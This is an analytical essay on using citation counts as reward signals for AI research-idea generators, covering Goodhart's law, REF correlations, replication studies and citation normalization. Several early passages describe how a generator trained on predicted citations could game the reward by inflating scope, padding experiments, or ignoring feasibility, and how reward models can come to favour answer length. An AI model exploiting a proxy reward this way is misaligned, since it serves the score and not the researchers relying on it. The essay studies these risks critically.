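An idea whose citation score is 2 standard deviations above the mean is in about the top 2%. If the correlation between citation score and quality is 0.3, ideas with that score average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and about a quarter of them are worse than the average idea. If the correlation is 0.5, they average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean.

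This shortfall is not yet a harm. A funder who expected the chosen ideas to be 2 standard deviations better than average will be disappointed, but will still do better than by choosing at random, which would give an average of 0. Stricter selection also helps, because ideas that score 3 standard deviations above the mean are better on average than ideas that score 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount a high score according to how unreliable it is. The discount gives the funder a realistic expectation, but if all the scores are equally unreliable, it doesn't change their order, so the funder picks the same ideas.

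Selecting on a score does harm only if quality falls as the score rises, or if pursuing the score uses up something valuable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often the two differ by an extreme amount. Long tails make harm more likely. The table assumes a bell curve, under which extreme discrepancies are very rare. Raw citation counts are heavily skewed, so the table may make them look like a better target than they are.

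In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between metric and goal holds in the ordinary range and breaks down outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. Suppose that among published machine learning papers, methods with more uses tend to be both better and more cited. A generator rewarded for predicted citations may keep broadening its proposals until it proposes one method for every task. The evaluator's training data contains no such paper, because nobody could have written one, so the evaluator extrapolates from ordinary papers and scores the proposal highly.

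Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that accompanies merit but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. Something similar could happen with citations. If laboratories with excellent staff have better ideas and also run larger experiments, experiment size would predict citations. A generator could then raise its score by adding an enormous experiment to a mediocre idea, and anyone who carried out the proposal would have to pay for the experiment.

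In the adversarial form, other people respond to the metric in pursuit of their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Thelwall expects evaluation by citations to encourage authors to solicit citations, and evaluation by language models to encourage them to tailor articles to the models. If a funder ranked applications by predicted citations, applicants would have a reason to do both. Any citations they gained this way would also enter the citation record, which supplies the training labels for the next evaluator.

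Prediction and optimization therefore carry different risks. Using citation forecasts to choose among existing papers mainly risks regressional Goodhart failures, at least while authors don't know about the forecasts. Training a generator also risks extremal and causal failures. This difference is the best technical reason for the weaker position, and it explains why high accuracy on published papers cannot show that an evaluator is safe to use as a reward model.

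### What the reward leaves out

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem, in which employees have several tasks but the employer can measure only some of them. If pay depends on the measured tasks, employees sensibly move their effort to them, and the other tasks suffer even when they matter more. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, applies this "multitask problem" to science. If AI reviewers reward papers for registering the analysis plan in advance, for example, authors will put more work into registration and less into better theory, which is harder to detect.

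You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, turn the argument into a small model of a researcher's choices. The researcher spends a share e of their effort on making claims true and the rest on making the work look good to a hurried judge. Reviewers properly check a share q of all work. The researcher's payoff is

f(e) + (1 - q) × γ × (1 - e)

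where f(e) is the reward for sound work, which rises with effort at a diminishing rate, and γ is the return on looking good. The researcher stops adding honest effort when a little more of it would bring in less than the same effort spent on appearances.

If f(e) is 2e - e², the best choice of e is 1 - (1 - q) × γ / 2, or zero if that is negative. With γ at 1 and 80% of work properly checked, the researcher spends 90% of their effort on truth. If reviewers check only 20%, the share falls to 60%. If AI writing tools then raise γ to 2.5, the share is zero with 20% of work checked and 75% with 80% checked. The exact figures depend on the choice of f, but less checking and a higher γ reduce the share in any case. You et al. name citation cascades, in which citations attract further citations, as one of the signals that take little effort to produce and that researchers may learn to pursue.

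Training reinforces only what affects the reward, so an idea generator can learn to neglect feasibility even though it has no working day to divide between tasks. If two proposals get the same predicted citations but only one is feasible, they receive the same advantage, and training doesn't favour the feasible one. If a bolder claim raises the prediction but makes the project impossible, training still favours it. Nobody carried out the generated ideas in the experiments by Tong and colleagues or by Kale and colleagues, so the equivalent of q was zero.

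In Li and Jacobson's experiment, selecting proposals by predicted citations did not measurably improve technical soundness, which is some evidence for the milder half of this argument. Soundness didn't fall either, but the experiment only selected among finished proposals, and repeated training would put far more pressure on whatever the score omits. Using several indicators, as the Leiden Manifesto advises, would help with measurable qualities but would still leave qualities without an indicator unrewarded.

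### The Fields medallists' complaint

Mathematicians are having a similar dispute about a much more exact metric. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Terence Tao (2026) posted on his blog. A week later, it had more than 7,000 signatures. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating these problems as a benchmark. They call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

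The signatories explain that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution over years, until ideally it reached a textbook that students could follow. The signatories say that AI solutions often arrive in a rush, without a proper write-up or an account of the new methods, and they fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers will destroy the conditions that give rise to new ideas. Tao (2026) adds in *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, that problem solving was a largely accurate proxy while proofs were scarce and became misaligned once AI made them abundant. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change of regime, a type of extremal Goodhart in which the metric enters a range where it relates differently to the goal.

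The declaration bears on citations, though it isn't about them. A proof is a far cleaner signal than a citation count, because a computer can check it and the author's fame doesn't affect the result. If even proofs can stop reflecting understanding when they become easy to produce, then citations look more vulnerable, because they depend on how busy people read and write. That inference is only as strong as the medallists' diagnosis. They know the field as well as anyone, but the declaration includes no measurement of the damage, and many of the effects they fear have not had time to appear.

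Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with them in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, already rests on thousands of pages of argument that no individual can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians may likewise have to interpret what AI systems produce. The two sides differ on whether understanding will follow once the answers exist. The multitask argument suggests that this depends on whether anyone still rewards the people who interpret them.

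### Peer review is a proxy too

Defenders of citation training can reasonably reply that nobody can observe scientific quality directly, so a developer who gives up citations has to use another proxy or do without an automatic reward. You et al., who are critical of proxy scores, say that a human review score is not a gold label for truth either, because reviewers have little time and rely on rules of thumb. Thelwall regards expert review as the best way to assess quality, but notes that experts disagree, cost a lot and may lack the right specialist knowledge. The Leiden Manifesto itself says that metrics can help to challenge bias in peer review.

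A list of the defects of citations therefore cannot settle the question, which depends on how citations compare with the alternatives. A developer has to ask how closely each proxy tracks quality, which varies by field for citations, and how easily a generator could raise the score without improving the idea. Defending the stronger position also requires showing that training without an automatic reward would be better than training with the best one available. The regressional calculation counts against that position, since selecting ideas by a proxy that has a correlation of only 0.3 with quality still gives better ideas than chance, as long as the other forms of Goodhart's law stay under control.

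Some researchers want a moratorium on AI-generated peer reviews until the systems are shown to be impossible to game. Hullman argues that no AI reviewer based on proxies could ever pass that test, because it would require a fixed set of detectable signs that identify good science in every context. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less consistent and less accurate, so a filter for accuracy would have counted against it.

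Hullman objects to systems that use uncertain signs of merit to rank or reject work, and she warns specifically against "turning heuristics into automated reward models". Her main examples are signals such as replication and robustness to different analyses, which she found in 23 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation. Citations are not on that list, but her argument covers them because they are also a contestable sign of merit. She does not object to automated checks for plagiarism, fake references or missing data, which a paper should pass whatever its merit.

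As a remedy, Hullman asks developers to state what a signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it should inform, when it will mislead and how authors will adapt to it. A signal's usefulness can vary sharply between decisions. In an example based on psychology studies, she calculated that a replication result helped a reader judge whether an earlier effect was large relative to the noise, but did not help them decide whether its reported direction was correct. Citations could likewise be informative about uptake and nearly useless for judging soundness, so a developer would have to defend them separately for each purpose.

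Her argument is also a problem for the weaker position, which relies on people to overrule the metric. Hullman points to studies in which people rely too heavily on AI advice, especially when they lack the time or expertise to check it. Even reviewers who don't accept the advice blindly may look at a paper differently after a system has ranked it or flagged a problem. A funder might show its reviewers citation forecasts purely as information, but a reviewer with hundreds of proposals and time to read only thirty may well use the forecasts to choose which ones to read.

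## Whether citations track research quality

The cases for and against training on citations both depend on how closely citations track research quality. Researchers test this by comparing citations with two proxies for quality: expert scores of published papers and the results of attempts to replicate published findings.

### Expert scores for 87,739 papers

The largest comparison draws on the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which directs about £2 billion of UK research funding a year. In its 2021 round, more than 1,000 experts on 34 subject panels scored 185,594 pieces of research for originality, significance and rigour, on a scale from one star (nationally recognized) to four (world-leading). Individual scores are confidential, but the REF gave one research team provisional scores on condition that it later delete them. In *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*,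 Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) compared those scores with citation counts for 87,739 journal articles from 2014 to 2018, using a logarithmic scale for the counts and adjusting them for field and year.

Articles with more citations tended to have higher scores in all 34 subjects, but the correlation ranged from almost zero to 0.57, in chemistry. Physics, biology and medicine also had some of the strongest correlations, and mathematical sciences had a correlation of 0.35. The arts and humanities had the weakest correlations, and most social sciences and engineering subjects fell between them and the natural sciences. In modern languages and linguistics the correlation was close to zero. Classics and theology had so few articles that their true correlations could be zero.

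The figures also depend on how fields are divided. The correlation for chemistry fell to 0.40 when the team used one commercial database's subject categories and to 0.42 when it used another's. The REF panels may group similar work better.

A correlation of 0.57 can sound better than it is. If scores and citations both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the paper with more citations also has the higher expert score in a share of pairs equal to

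1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. The table applies this to three of the correlations. The last column is for pairs whose citation gap is 1.5 times the standard deviation of such gaps.

| Correlation | Example | Agreement on random pairs | Agreement on pairs with a wide citation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | Chemistry | 69% | 85% |
| 0.35 | Mathematical sciences | 61% | 71% |
| 0.10 | Some arts and humanities subjects | 53% | 56% |

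Keeping only pairs with a wide citation gap, as Tong and colleagues did, therefore improves the labels a lot in chemistry but hardly at all in the fields where citations track expert opinion least. Most of their pairs came from physics, where citations track it relatively well.

### No citation count guarantees excellence

Thelwall and colleagues also looked for a citation level above which every article was world-leading (four stars). They checked the 25 articles with the highest citation scores in each subject. No subject had four stars for all 25, although seven came close. In most subjects, an article at the very top of the citation ranking was likely to fall short of four stars. Allowing up to five years for citations to accumulate did not change the result. Five groups of 25 articles with similar citation scores consisted entirely of four-star work, but none was the most-cited group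 in its subject.

This test is demanding, because even if 90% of the most-cited articles in a subject deserved four stars, a group of 25 would have a perfect record only 7% of the time. The seven near misses therefore support using citations in those subjects. In the other subjects the result is more damaging, because it rules out even the weaker claim that citations are dependable at the top of the range but unreliable in the middle.

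In most subjects, average expert scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of citations, so going from 10 to 20 citations predicts about the same rise in score as going from 100 to 200. A developer who used raw citation counts as the reward would reward the second increase ten times as much as the first.

### Why departments give higher correlations than papers

Older studies found much higher correlations when they compared the average citations of whole university departments with their average peer review scores. Thelwall and colleagues list correlations of 0.9 for psychology, 0.8 for music and 0.7 for archaeology. The figure for music is surprising, given how weak the relationship is for individual articles in the arts.

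Averaging explains most of the difference. A single paper's citations depend partly on luck and on influences peculiar to that paper, which largely cancel out over a department's whole output. Suppose a share b of the variation in both quality and citations lies between departments, and the rest lies between papers in the same department. Let R be the correlation between the departments' underlying averages, and w the correlation between papers within a department. For averages of n papers, the correlation is

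[b × R + (1 - b) × w / n] / [b + (1 - b) / n]

With b at 0.1, R at 0.9 and w at 0.2, the correlation is 0.27 for single papers, 0.57 for averages of 10 papers and 0.79 for averages of 50. Citations would then rank large departments well, but within each department the more cited of two papers would be the better one only 56% of the time.

A training label usually compares two individual papers, so the low figure describes its accuracy. Training on many labels can average out luck, as a department's total does, but it can't remove a bias against a whole class of papers. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a field that uses several methods but cites qualitative research less than it deserves.

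### How good the expert scores are

The panel scores have errors of their own. Two assessors scored each piece of research and then agreed on a result. Each assessor had about 370 pieces to score in roughly a year, alongside an academic job, and Thelwall and colleagues think this workload ruled out detailed assessment. Some papers also fell outside the expertise of everyone on their panel. For example, the panel covering library and information science had no specialist in citation analysis.

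Other evidence suggests that expert judgments of papers can be very inconsistent. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) describes a study in which researchers resubmitted 12 published psychology articles under changed author names. Reviewers rejected most of them, citing serious flaws in the methods. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two independent panels review the same random sample of submissions. They estimated that about 60% of decisions were arbitrary, on a measure that would give 78% for purely random decisions and 0% for perfectly consistent ones.

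Random errors in the scores make citations look worse than they are. The observed correlation is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the citations)

where reliability is the share of variation that isn't random error. If the scores had a reliability of 0.6 and citations 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.42. A low correlation can therefore be partly the fault of the experts. The same problem affects any test of an evaluator against conference review scores.

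The choice of papers probably lowers the correlations too. Each researcher submitted one to five pieces, normally their best, so the panels saw little weak work. If the correlation among all papers were 0.5, and the spread in quality among submitted papers were 70% as large as among all papers, the correlation among submitted papers would be about 0.37. Citations may be better at separating good papers from poor ones than at ranking papers that universities already consider good.

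Other influences raise the correlations. Eleven of the 34 panels could consult citation data when their two assessors disagreed, which makes part of the agreement between quality scores and citations circular. Assessors and citing authors may also both give extra credit to a famous journal. Articles in multidisciplinary journals had an unusually high correlation, which Thelwall and colleagues attribute to *Nature* and *Science*, whose articles do well on both measures. If assessors were responding partly to the journal's name, that would raise the correlation without making citations a better guide to quality. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so the published correlations could be too low or too high.

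### Citations and failed replications

A REF score combines originality, significance and rigour, so citations could track significance closely and still be weak evidence of whether a finding is true. Replication, in which another team repeats a study with new data, tests soundness more directly.

The best-known result counts against citations as a measure of quality. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from three large replication projects, covering psychology, economics and social science published in *Nature* and *Science*. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after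 the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure to replicate.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. Before the replications, experts had bet on which findings would hold up, and the papers they doubted also had more citations. If this explanation is right, journal selection could create the pattern even if interest and reliability were unrelated among submitted papers. Journals would reject papers that were both dull and doubtful, leaving a published record with many that were exciting but doubtful, or dull but reliable. An evaluator trained on that record could learn to prefer surprising claims. But the data include no rejected papers, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

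Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that fail to replicate receive 153 more citations than papers that replicate, which a press release misreported as 153 times as many. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post with the same title as their paper, points out this error. It also objects to calling a paper nonreplicable because one repeat of the study missed a statistical cutoff. The gap also varies by sample. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that it is small and not statistically significant in the psychology project alone. Their largest estimate came from *Nature* and *Science*, which contributed only 21 papers.

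Dougherty and Horne studied a larger sample of 190 replication attempts, mostly in psychology, of which 80 succeeded. Citations did not predict which attempts would succeed, and the evidence favoured no relationship by about 75 to 1. Dougherty and Horne also ran an automated check on 667,208 statistical tests in 45,144 articles. About 12.6% of the articles had an error that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. These articles averaged 52.1 citations, compared with 46.8 for the rest, but the relationship disappeared once the analysis controlled for the number of tests, the year and the area of psychology. Highly cited papers did not report noticeably stronger statistical evidence either.

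Citation counts in psychology are most likely almost unrelated to soundness, rather than negatively related to it. This is still a serious problem for a training label, because an evaluator trained on citations would not learn to prefer the sounder of two equally interesting studies.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications from SCORE, a newer and broader programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. If citations can't distinguish the papers that replicated from those that didn't, a large evaluator trained on citations will have learned from many findings that wouldn't replicate.

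Replication is a difficult standard to use, however, because the success rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. They did not examine what predicts success. A related analysis, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, found that forecasts of replicability by people and machines had a median correlation of only 0.23 with the outcomes. Other possible signs of credibility had a median absolute correlation of 0.08 with measures of whether results could be repeated. Citations are not unusual in failing to predict replication, since measures designed for the purpose also do poorly.

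### Whether citations respond to corrections

Citations would be a better long-run measure if researchers stopped citing a finding once it failed to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number expected from its earlier record. This avoids comparing failed papers with successful ones, which may differ in many other ways. After a failed replication, predicted citations fell 14%, from 24.09 to 20.82 a year, and the decline grew with time.

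This finding doesn't contradict Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's, since a paper can lose 14% of its citations and still have more than papers that replicated. Clark and colleagues also can't be sure that the failed replications caused the decline, because critical articles and changes in research methods may have appeared at about the same time. Some of the remaining citations criticize the original paper, so approving citations probably fell by more than 14%.

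Citations adjust even less to failed replications in economics. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters and Fiala studied replications that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020 as comments on earlier papers. The comments received few citations and had no effect on citations to the original papers, even when they identified substantive problems. A survey found that the replicators and the original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. Waiting longer before using citation counts as labels would therefore remove only a little of the credit that failed findings receive.

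### Fields where sound work does well

Results from other fields are more favourable. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* (Höpfl, Pleiss and Radde, 2023) examined 328 published models of biological processes, such as chemical reactions inside cells. A model counted as reproducible if other researchers could rebuild it and obtain at least one of its main results with different software. Among papers from 2013 to 2020, those with reproducible models had on average 3.4 more citations than the others, or about 30% more. Differences in journal impact factors did not explain the gap.

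The relationship between reproducibility and citations was absent from the full sample, which goes back to 1985. Höpfl and colleagues explain that older models were often small enough to understand from the text, whereas researchers can reuse a large modern model only if its code works. On this account, reproducibility brings more citations when other researchers need it for their own work. A reproducible model may still describe the cell wrongly, so reproducibility is only part of soundness. Careful authors may also write better papers in other respects, so reproducibility may not have caused the whole citation advantage.

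In medicine, very highly cited studies have recently tended to hold up when tested. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) identified 89 treatment studies with more than 2,000 citations each. Of the 24 with a suitable replication, 20 (83%) held up, and the original studies did not systematically exaggerate the effects. A well-known earlier study of highly cited research from 1990 to 2003 found that 44% of results were replicated, 16% were contradicted, 16% were exaggerated and the rest were untested, so about 58% of the tested results were replicated.

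The improvement may have little to do with citations. Of the 89 studies, 81 were randomized controlled trials and 80 appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so strict methods and strict reviewing could explain their success. The study also has no comparison group of trials with few citations, and 65 of the 89 had no suitable replication. The study still shows that highly cited work can be mostly sound in a field with high standards of evidence. An evaluator trained on such work would at least have good examples to learn from.

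### What a language model already knows about quality

Even where citations track quality, training on them helps only if they add to what a language model can already judge. Several studies have used models to score papers by the REF's criteria. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) gave 58 articles from one UK university department to three models, since superseded, and averaged 30 scores for each article. The averages had a moderate positive correlation with the department's private ratings, whether the models were given the full text or only the title and abstract.

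Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing at quality rather than evaluating the work, because nobody can check an article's methods from its abstract. The models' written reports were also more general and repetitive than the experts'. Having to guess is less of a drawback for research judgment than for peer review, since an evaluator of untested ideas never has results to check. But a guess from an abstract may depend on the same surface features that attract citations.

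Larger studies suggest that this ability extends across research. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, summarize evidence that scores from ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small older model, correlate positively with a stand-in for REF scores in every field. The correlations are strongest in the health and physical sciences and weakest in the arts and humanities, much as they are for citations. This may be because quality is easier to recognize from the outside in the sciences. Expert scores may also be less consistent in the humanities, which would lower any measure's correlation with them. In that case, citations are a somewhat better guide to work in the humanities than the REF figures suggest.

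The value of adding citations to a model's scores depends on three correlations. Let c be the correlation between citations and expert scores, m the correlation between the model's scores and expert scores, and s the correlation between citations and the model's scores. In the best weighted sum of the two measures, citations get a positive weight only if

c > m × s

If c and m are both 0.4 and s is 0.5, the combination has a correlation of 0.46 with expert scores, a modest improvement on either measure alone. If m stays at 0.4 but c is 0.1 and s is 0.25, citations add nothing. These values are hypothetical, but they show why a developer needs expert scores for at least some papers to measure all three correlations. They are also consistent with the control experiment by Tong and colleagues, in which a reward model without citation training produced most of the improvement in generated ideas.

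### Use, attention and a varying share of quality

These results make more sense if citations mainly record use and attention. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, thought citations reflect a source's usefulness rather than its quality. Other modellers can use a reproducible model, and an author who needs support for an argument can use a striking psychology result whether or not it would replicate. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* likewise treats citations as a good proxy for scientific interest but not as a predictor of replicability.

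Quality contributes to use and attention, but by very different amounts in different fields. Citations and expert scores share about 32% of their variation (the square of their correlation) in chemistry, 12% in mathematical sciences and 1% in a field with a correlation of 0.1. The rest includes random error in both measures and influences such as a topic's popularity. An evaluator that always predicted which paper was cited more would still disagree with the experts on about 31% of random pairs in chemistry and 47% in fields where the correlation is only 0.1.

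## Whether normalization and hit-paper labels make papers comparable

Thelwall and colleagues adjusted citation counts for field and year before comparing them with expert scores, because raw counts depend heavily on both. The average paper in cell biology can receive more than ten times as many citations as the average paper in mathematics, according to *Source normalized indicators of citation impact* (Waltman and van Eck, 2012). Fields differ partly because papers in some fields have longer reference lists. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations, and a review article can attract citations that would otherwise go to the studies it summarizes. An evaluator trained on raw counts could do well just by recognizing cell biology, old papers and reviews.

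### Four ways to adjust a count

Let c be a paper's citation count, and let its reference set be all the papers from the same field and year. Four common adjustments are:

- The field-normalized citation score is c / m, where m is the average citation count in the reference set.
- The log-transformed score is ln(1 + c) / L, where L is the average of ln(1 + c) in the reference set. Logarithms reduce the influence of a few enormous counts, and adding 1 allows for papers without citations.
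- The percentile rank is 100 × n / N, where N is the number of papers in the reference set and n is the number with c citations or fewer.
- Source normalization gives each citation a weight of 1 / r, where r is the number of recent references in the citing paper, and adds up the weights.

Suppose a field published ten papers in one year, and they now have 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 30 and 38 citations. The average is 10 and L is about 1.82.

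| Citations | Field-normalized score | Log-transformed score | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 40 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.32 | 80 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.89 | 90 |
| 38 | 3.8 | 2.02 | 100 |

These three scores always rank papers from one reference set in the same order, so they can't change the label on a pair of papers from the same field and year. A developer who compares only such pairs has already normalized the data. The choice of score matters when papers come from different reference sets or when someone averages the scores.

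Reinforcement learning in effect averages scores, because it favours the kind of idea with the highest expected reward. Suppose a safe idea in this field would always get 12 citations, while a risky one would have a 15% chance of getting 100 and would otherwise get 2. The risky idea has the higher expected field-normalized score, at 1.67 against 1.20, but the safe idea has the higher expected log-transformed score, at 1.41 against 0.90. The developer's choice of formula therefore determines how much risk the generator learns to take.

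Averages of real citation data also depend on the formula. *How large is the error effect...* (Tang, 2025) scored the papers of 1,000 universities in each of four fields. In chemistry, universities' average percentile ranks correlated at only 0.77 with their average citation counts. One of the 20 universities with the most physics papers moved 159 places when Tang switched from citations to percentile ranks. Tang regards such shifts as errors, though fairly small ones overall. They could equally reflect a reasonable decision to give less weight to a few very successful papers.

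Source normalization gives each citation a weight of 1 divided by the number of recent references in the citing paper, so it needs no list of fields. Six citations from mathematics papers with 10 recent references each count as much as 30 citations from biology papers with 50 each. Waltman and van Eck suggest that this may be more accurate than normalizing by field category. But papers on a growing topic still have an advantage. The weights from each citing paper add up to 1, so if 2,000 papers this year cite only the 1,000 papers that the same topic produced last year, those 1,000 papers receive an average score of 2, whatever their quality.

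### One paper, two fields

The other three adjustments require someone to decide which field a paper belongs to. A paper with 30 citations scores 3.0 if the average in its field is 10, but 0.75 if the average is 40, so reclassifying it can move it from above average to below average. If a database lists the paper under both fields, the usual method averages the two scores and gives 1.875.

A paper's normalized score also depends on which papers the database includes. Suppose a field's 1,000 papers average 10 citations, and the database then adds 250 uncited papers from national journals. The field average drops to 8, and the score of a paper with 30 citations rises from 3.0 to 3.75.

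Field classifications vary greatly in detail. Web of Science sorts journals into about 250 categories, which works badly for journals such as *Nature* that publish in every field. The Leiden Ranking of universities uses about 4,000 fields, which an algorithm creates by grouping papers that cite one another. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, compared these two approaches for 130 research groups at a European university. The groups' average field-normalized scores under the two systems correlated at 0.91. The correlation was 0.87 for the share of a group's papers in the most-cited 10% of their field. This share differed between the two systems by more than 5 percentage points for 14.6% of the groups.

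Each group had at least 50 papers, so some of the changes to individual papers would have cancelled out. They would not cancel out in a training label, which applies to a single paper. Haunschild, Daniels and Bornmann (2021), in *Scores of a specific field-normalized indicator calculated with different approaches of field-categorization*, scored 256,743 individual papers, mostly in chemistry and the life sciences, with the same formula under six classification systems. They sorted the results into four classes, from poorly to outstandingly cited.

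The Web of Science categories and a system of 3,822 citation-based fields put 81.5% of papers in the same class, so nearly one in five would have received a different label. This percentage overstates the agreement, because citations are so skewed that most papers fall into the lowest class under any system. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.66. Some other pairs of systems agreed more closely and some less, but Haunschild and colleagues had expected better agreement overall, since research evaluators use all these approaches for similar purposes.

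### Normalizing away the choice of topic

Waltman and van Eck conclude that the choice of how narrowly to define fields when normalizing citations is a value judgment and depends on the purpose of the analysis. Information science receives fewer citations than the life sciences, so a fair score should correct for the difference. But within information science, studies that measure science receive more citations than library studies, and among those studies, work on citations receives more than work on co-authorship. Narrower fields would correct for these differences too, but Waltman and van Eck point out that someone who keeps making such corrections will eventually treat all variation as noise.

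This creates a dilemma for research judgment, because choosing a topic is a large part of deciding what to work on. Suppose a field has equal numbers of papers on two topics, A and B. Papers on A average 40 citations and papers on B average 10, so the field average is 25.

| Paper | Citations | Score within the field | Score within its topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic A | 40 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| On topic B | 20 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

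An evaluator trained with the broad reference set learns to rank the ordinary paper on the popular topic, A, above the unusually successful paper on the less popular one. Training with the narrow set reverses that ranking but doesn't teach the evaluator whether topic A was the better choice. Topic A may attract citations because it is important, in which case narrow normalization discards useful information, or because it is crowded, in which case broad normalization gives papers higher scores for being on a crowded topic. Citation counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

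Normalizing citations within a narrow reference set can make them a worse measure of quality. Waltman and van Eck report that in data from Britain's Research Assessment Exercise, the predecessor of the REF, citation scores normalized by field correlated significantly with peer reviewers' judgments, while scores normalized by journal hardly correlated at all. Better papers tend to appear in better journals, so comparing a paper only with others in the same journal probably removes much of the difference in quality along with the difference in citation habits.

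A developer could choose the reference set to fit the task. Narrow sets suit an evaluator that compares designs for the same experiment. An evaluator that chooses between problems needs broad sets and evidence other than citations that the popular problems deserve their popularity.

### Hit or miss

A hit-paper label replaces the score with a yes or no. It is easy to explain, and it limits the influence of extreme citation counts, since a paper with 5,000 citations gets the same label as one that just passes the threshold. It also gives every field and year the same share of hits. This prevents heavily cited fields from dominating, but it relies on the assumption that good papers are equally common in every field and year.

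The yes/no cut loses a lot of information. If the threshold is 21 citations, papers with 21 and 2,000 get the same label, as do papers with 0 and 20, but papers with 20 and 21 get different labels. Luck therefore decides many labels near the threshold. Even if a paper's count varied around its expected value only as much as randomly timed events do (a Poisson distribution), a paper with an expected count of 25 would miss the threshold 19% of the time, and one with an expected count of 15 would reach it 8% of the time. Real counts vary more than this because citations attract further citations.

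Ties at the cutoff add another arbitrary choice. Imagine that 80 of a field's 1,000 papers have more than 20 citations and another 40 have exactly 20. Requiring 21 citations makes 8% of the papers hits and requiring 20 makes 12%, so no threshold selects exactly the top 10%. One solution is to count each tied paper as half a hit, which a training algorithm can treat as a 50% probability of being a hit.

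Hits are also rare by definition. An evaluator that predicts that no paper will reach the top 1% is right 99% of the time, so accuracy is not very informative unless the developer balances the test set. Several classes keep more information than a single hit label. *BIP! Ranker* (Kanellos, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis, 2026) describes software that sorts papers into the top 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% and the rest. But the bottom class still covers 90% of papers, including most of those a working researcher would have to choose between.

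A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem of validity either, since even the most-cited articles in the REF data were not all world-leading.

### How long to wait

Every citation count also depends on how long after publication it is taken. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), a study of early and late recognition, describes well-cited papers as usually receiving most of their citations within three to five years. A window of that length would give most of them a reasonable label.

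Papers that wait much longer are called sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citation count in the year of publication to its count in its most-cited year. For every year in between, they divided the gap between the line and the actual count by the actual count, or by 1 if there were no citations. The sum of these values is the paper's beauty coefficient.

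If a paper has no citations until year 10, when it receives 10, its coefficient is 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 9 = 45. If its yearly citations rise steadily from 0 to 10 over the same period, the coefficient is zero. One physics paper from 1951 attracted little notice until 1994 and has a coefficient of 1,722. When the team randomly reassigned citations in the physics data, the highest coefficient was 30, so chance does not explain the extreme cases.

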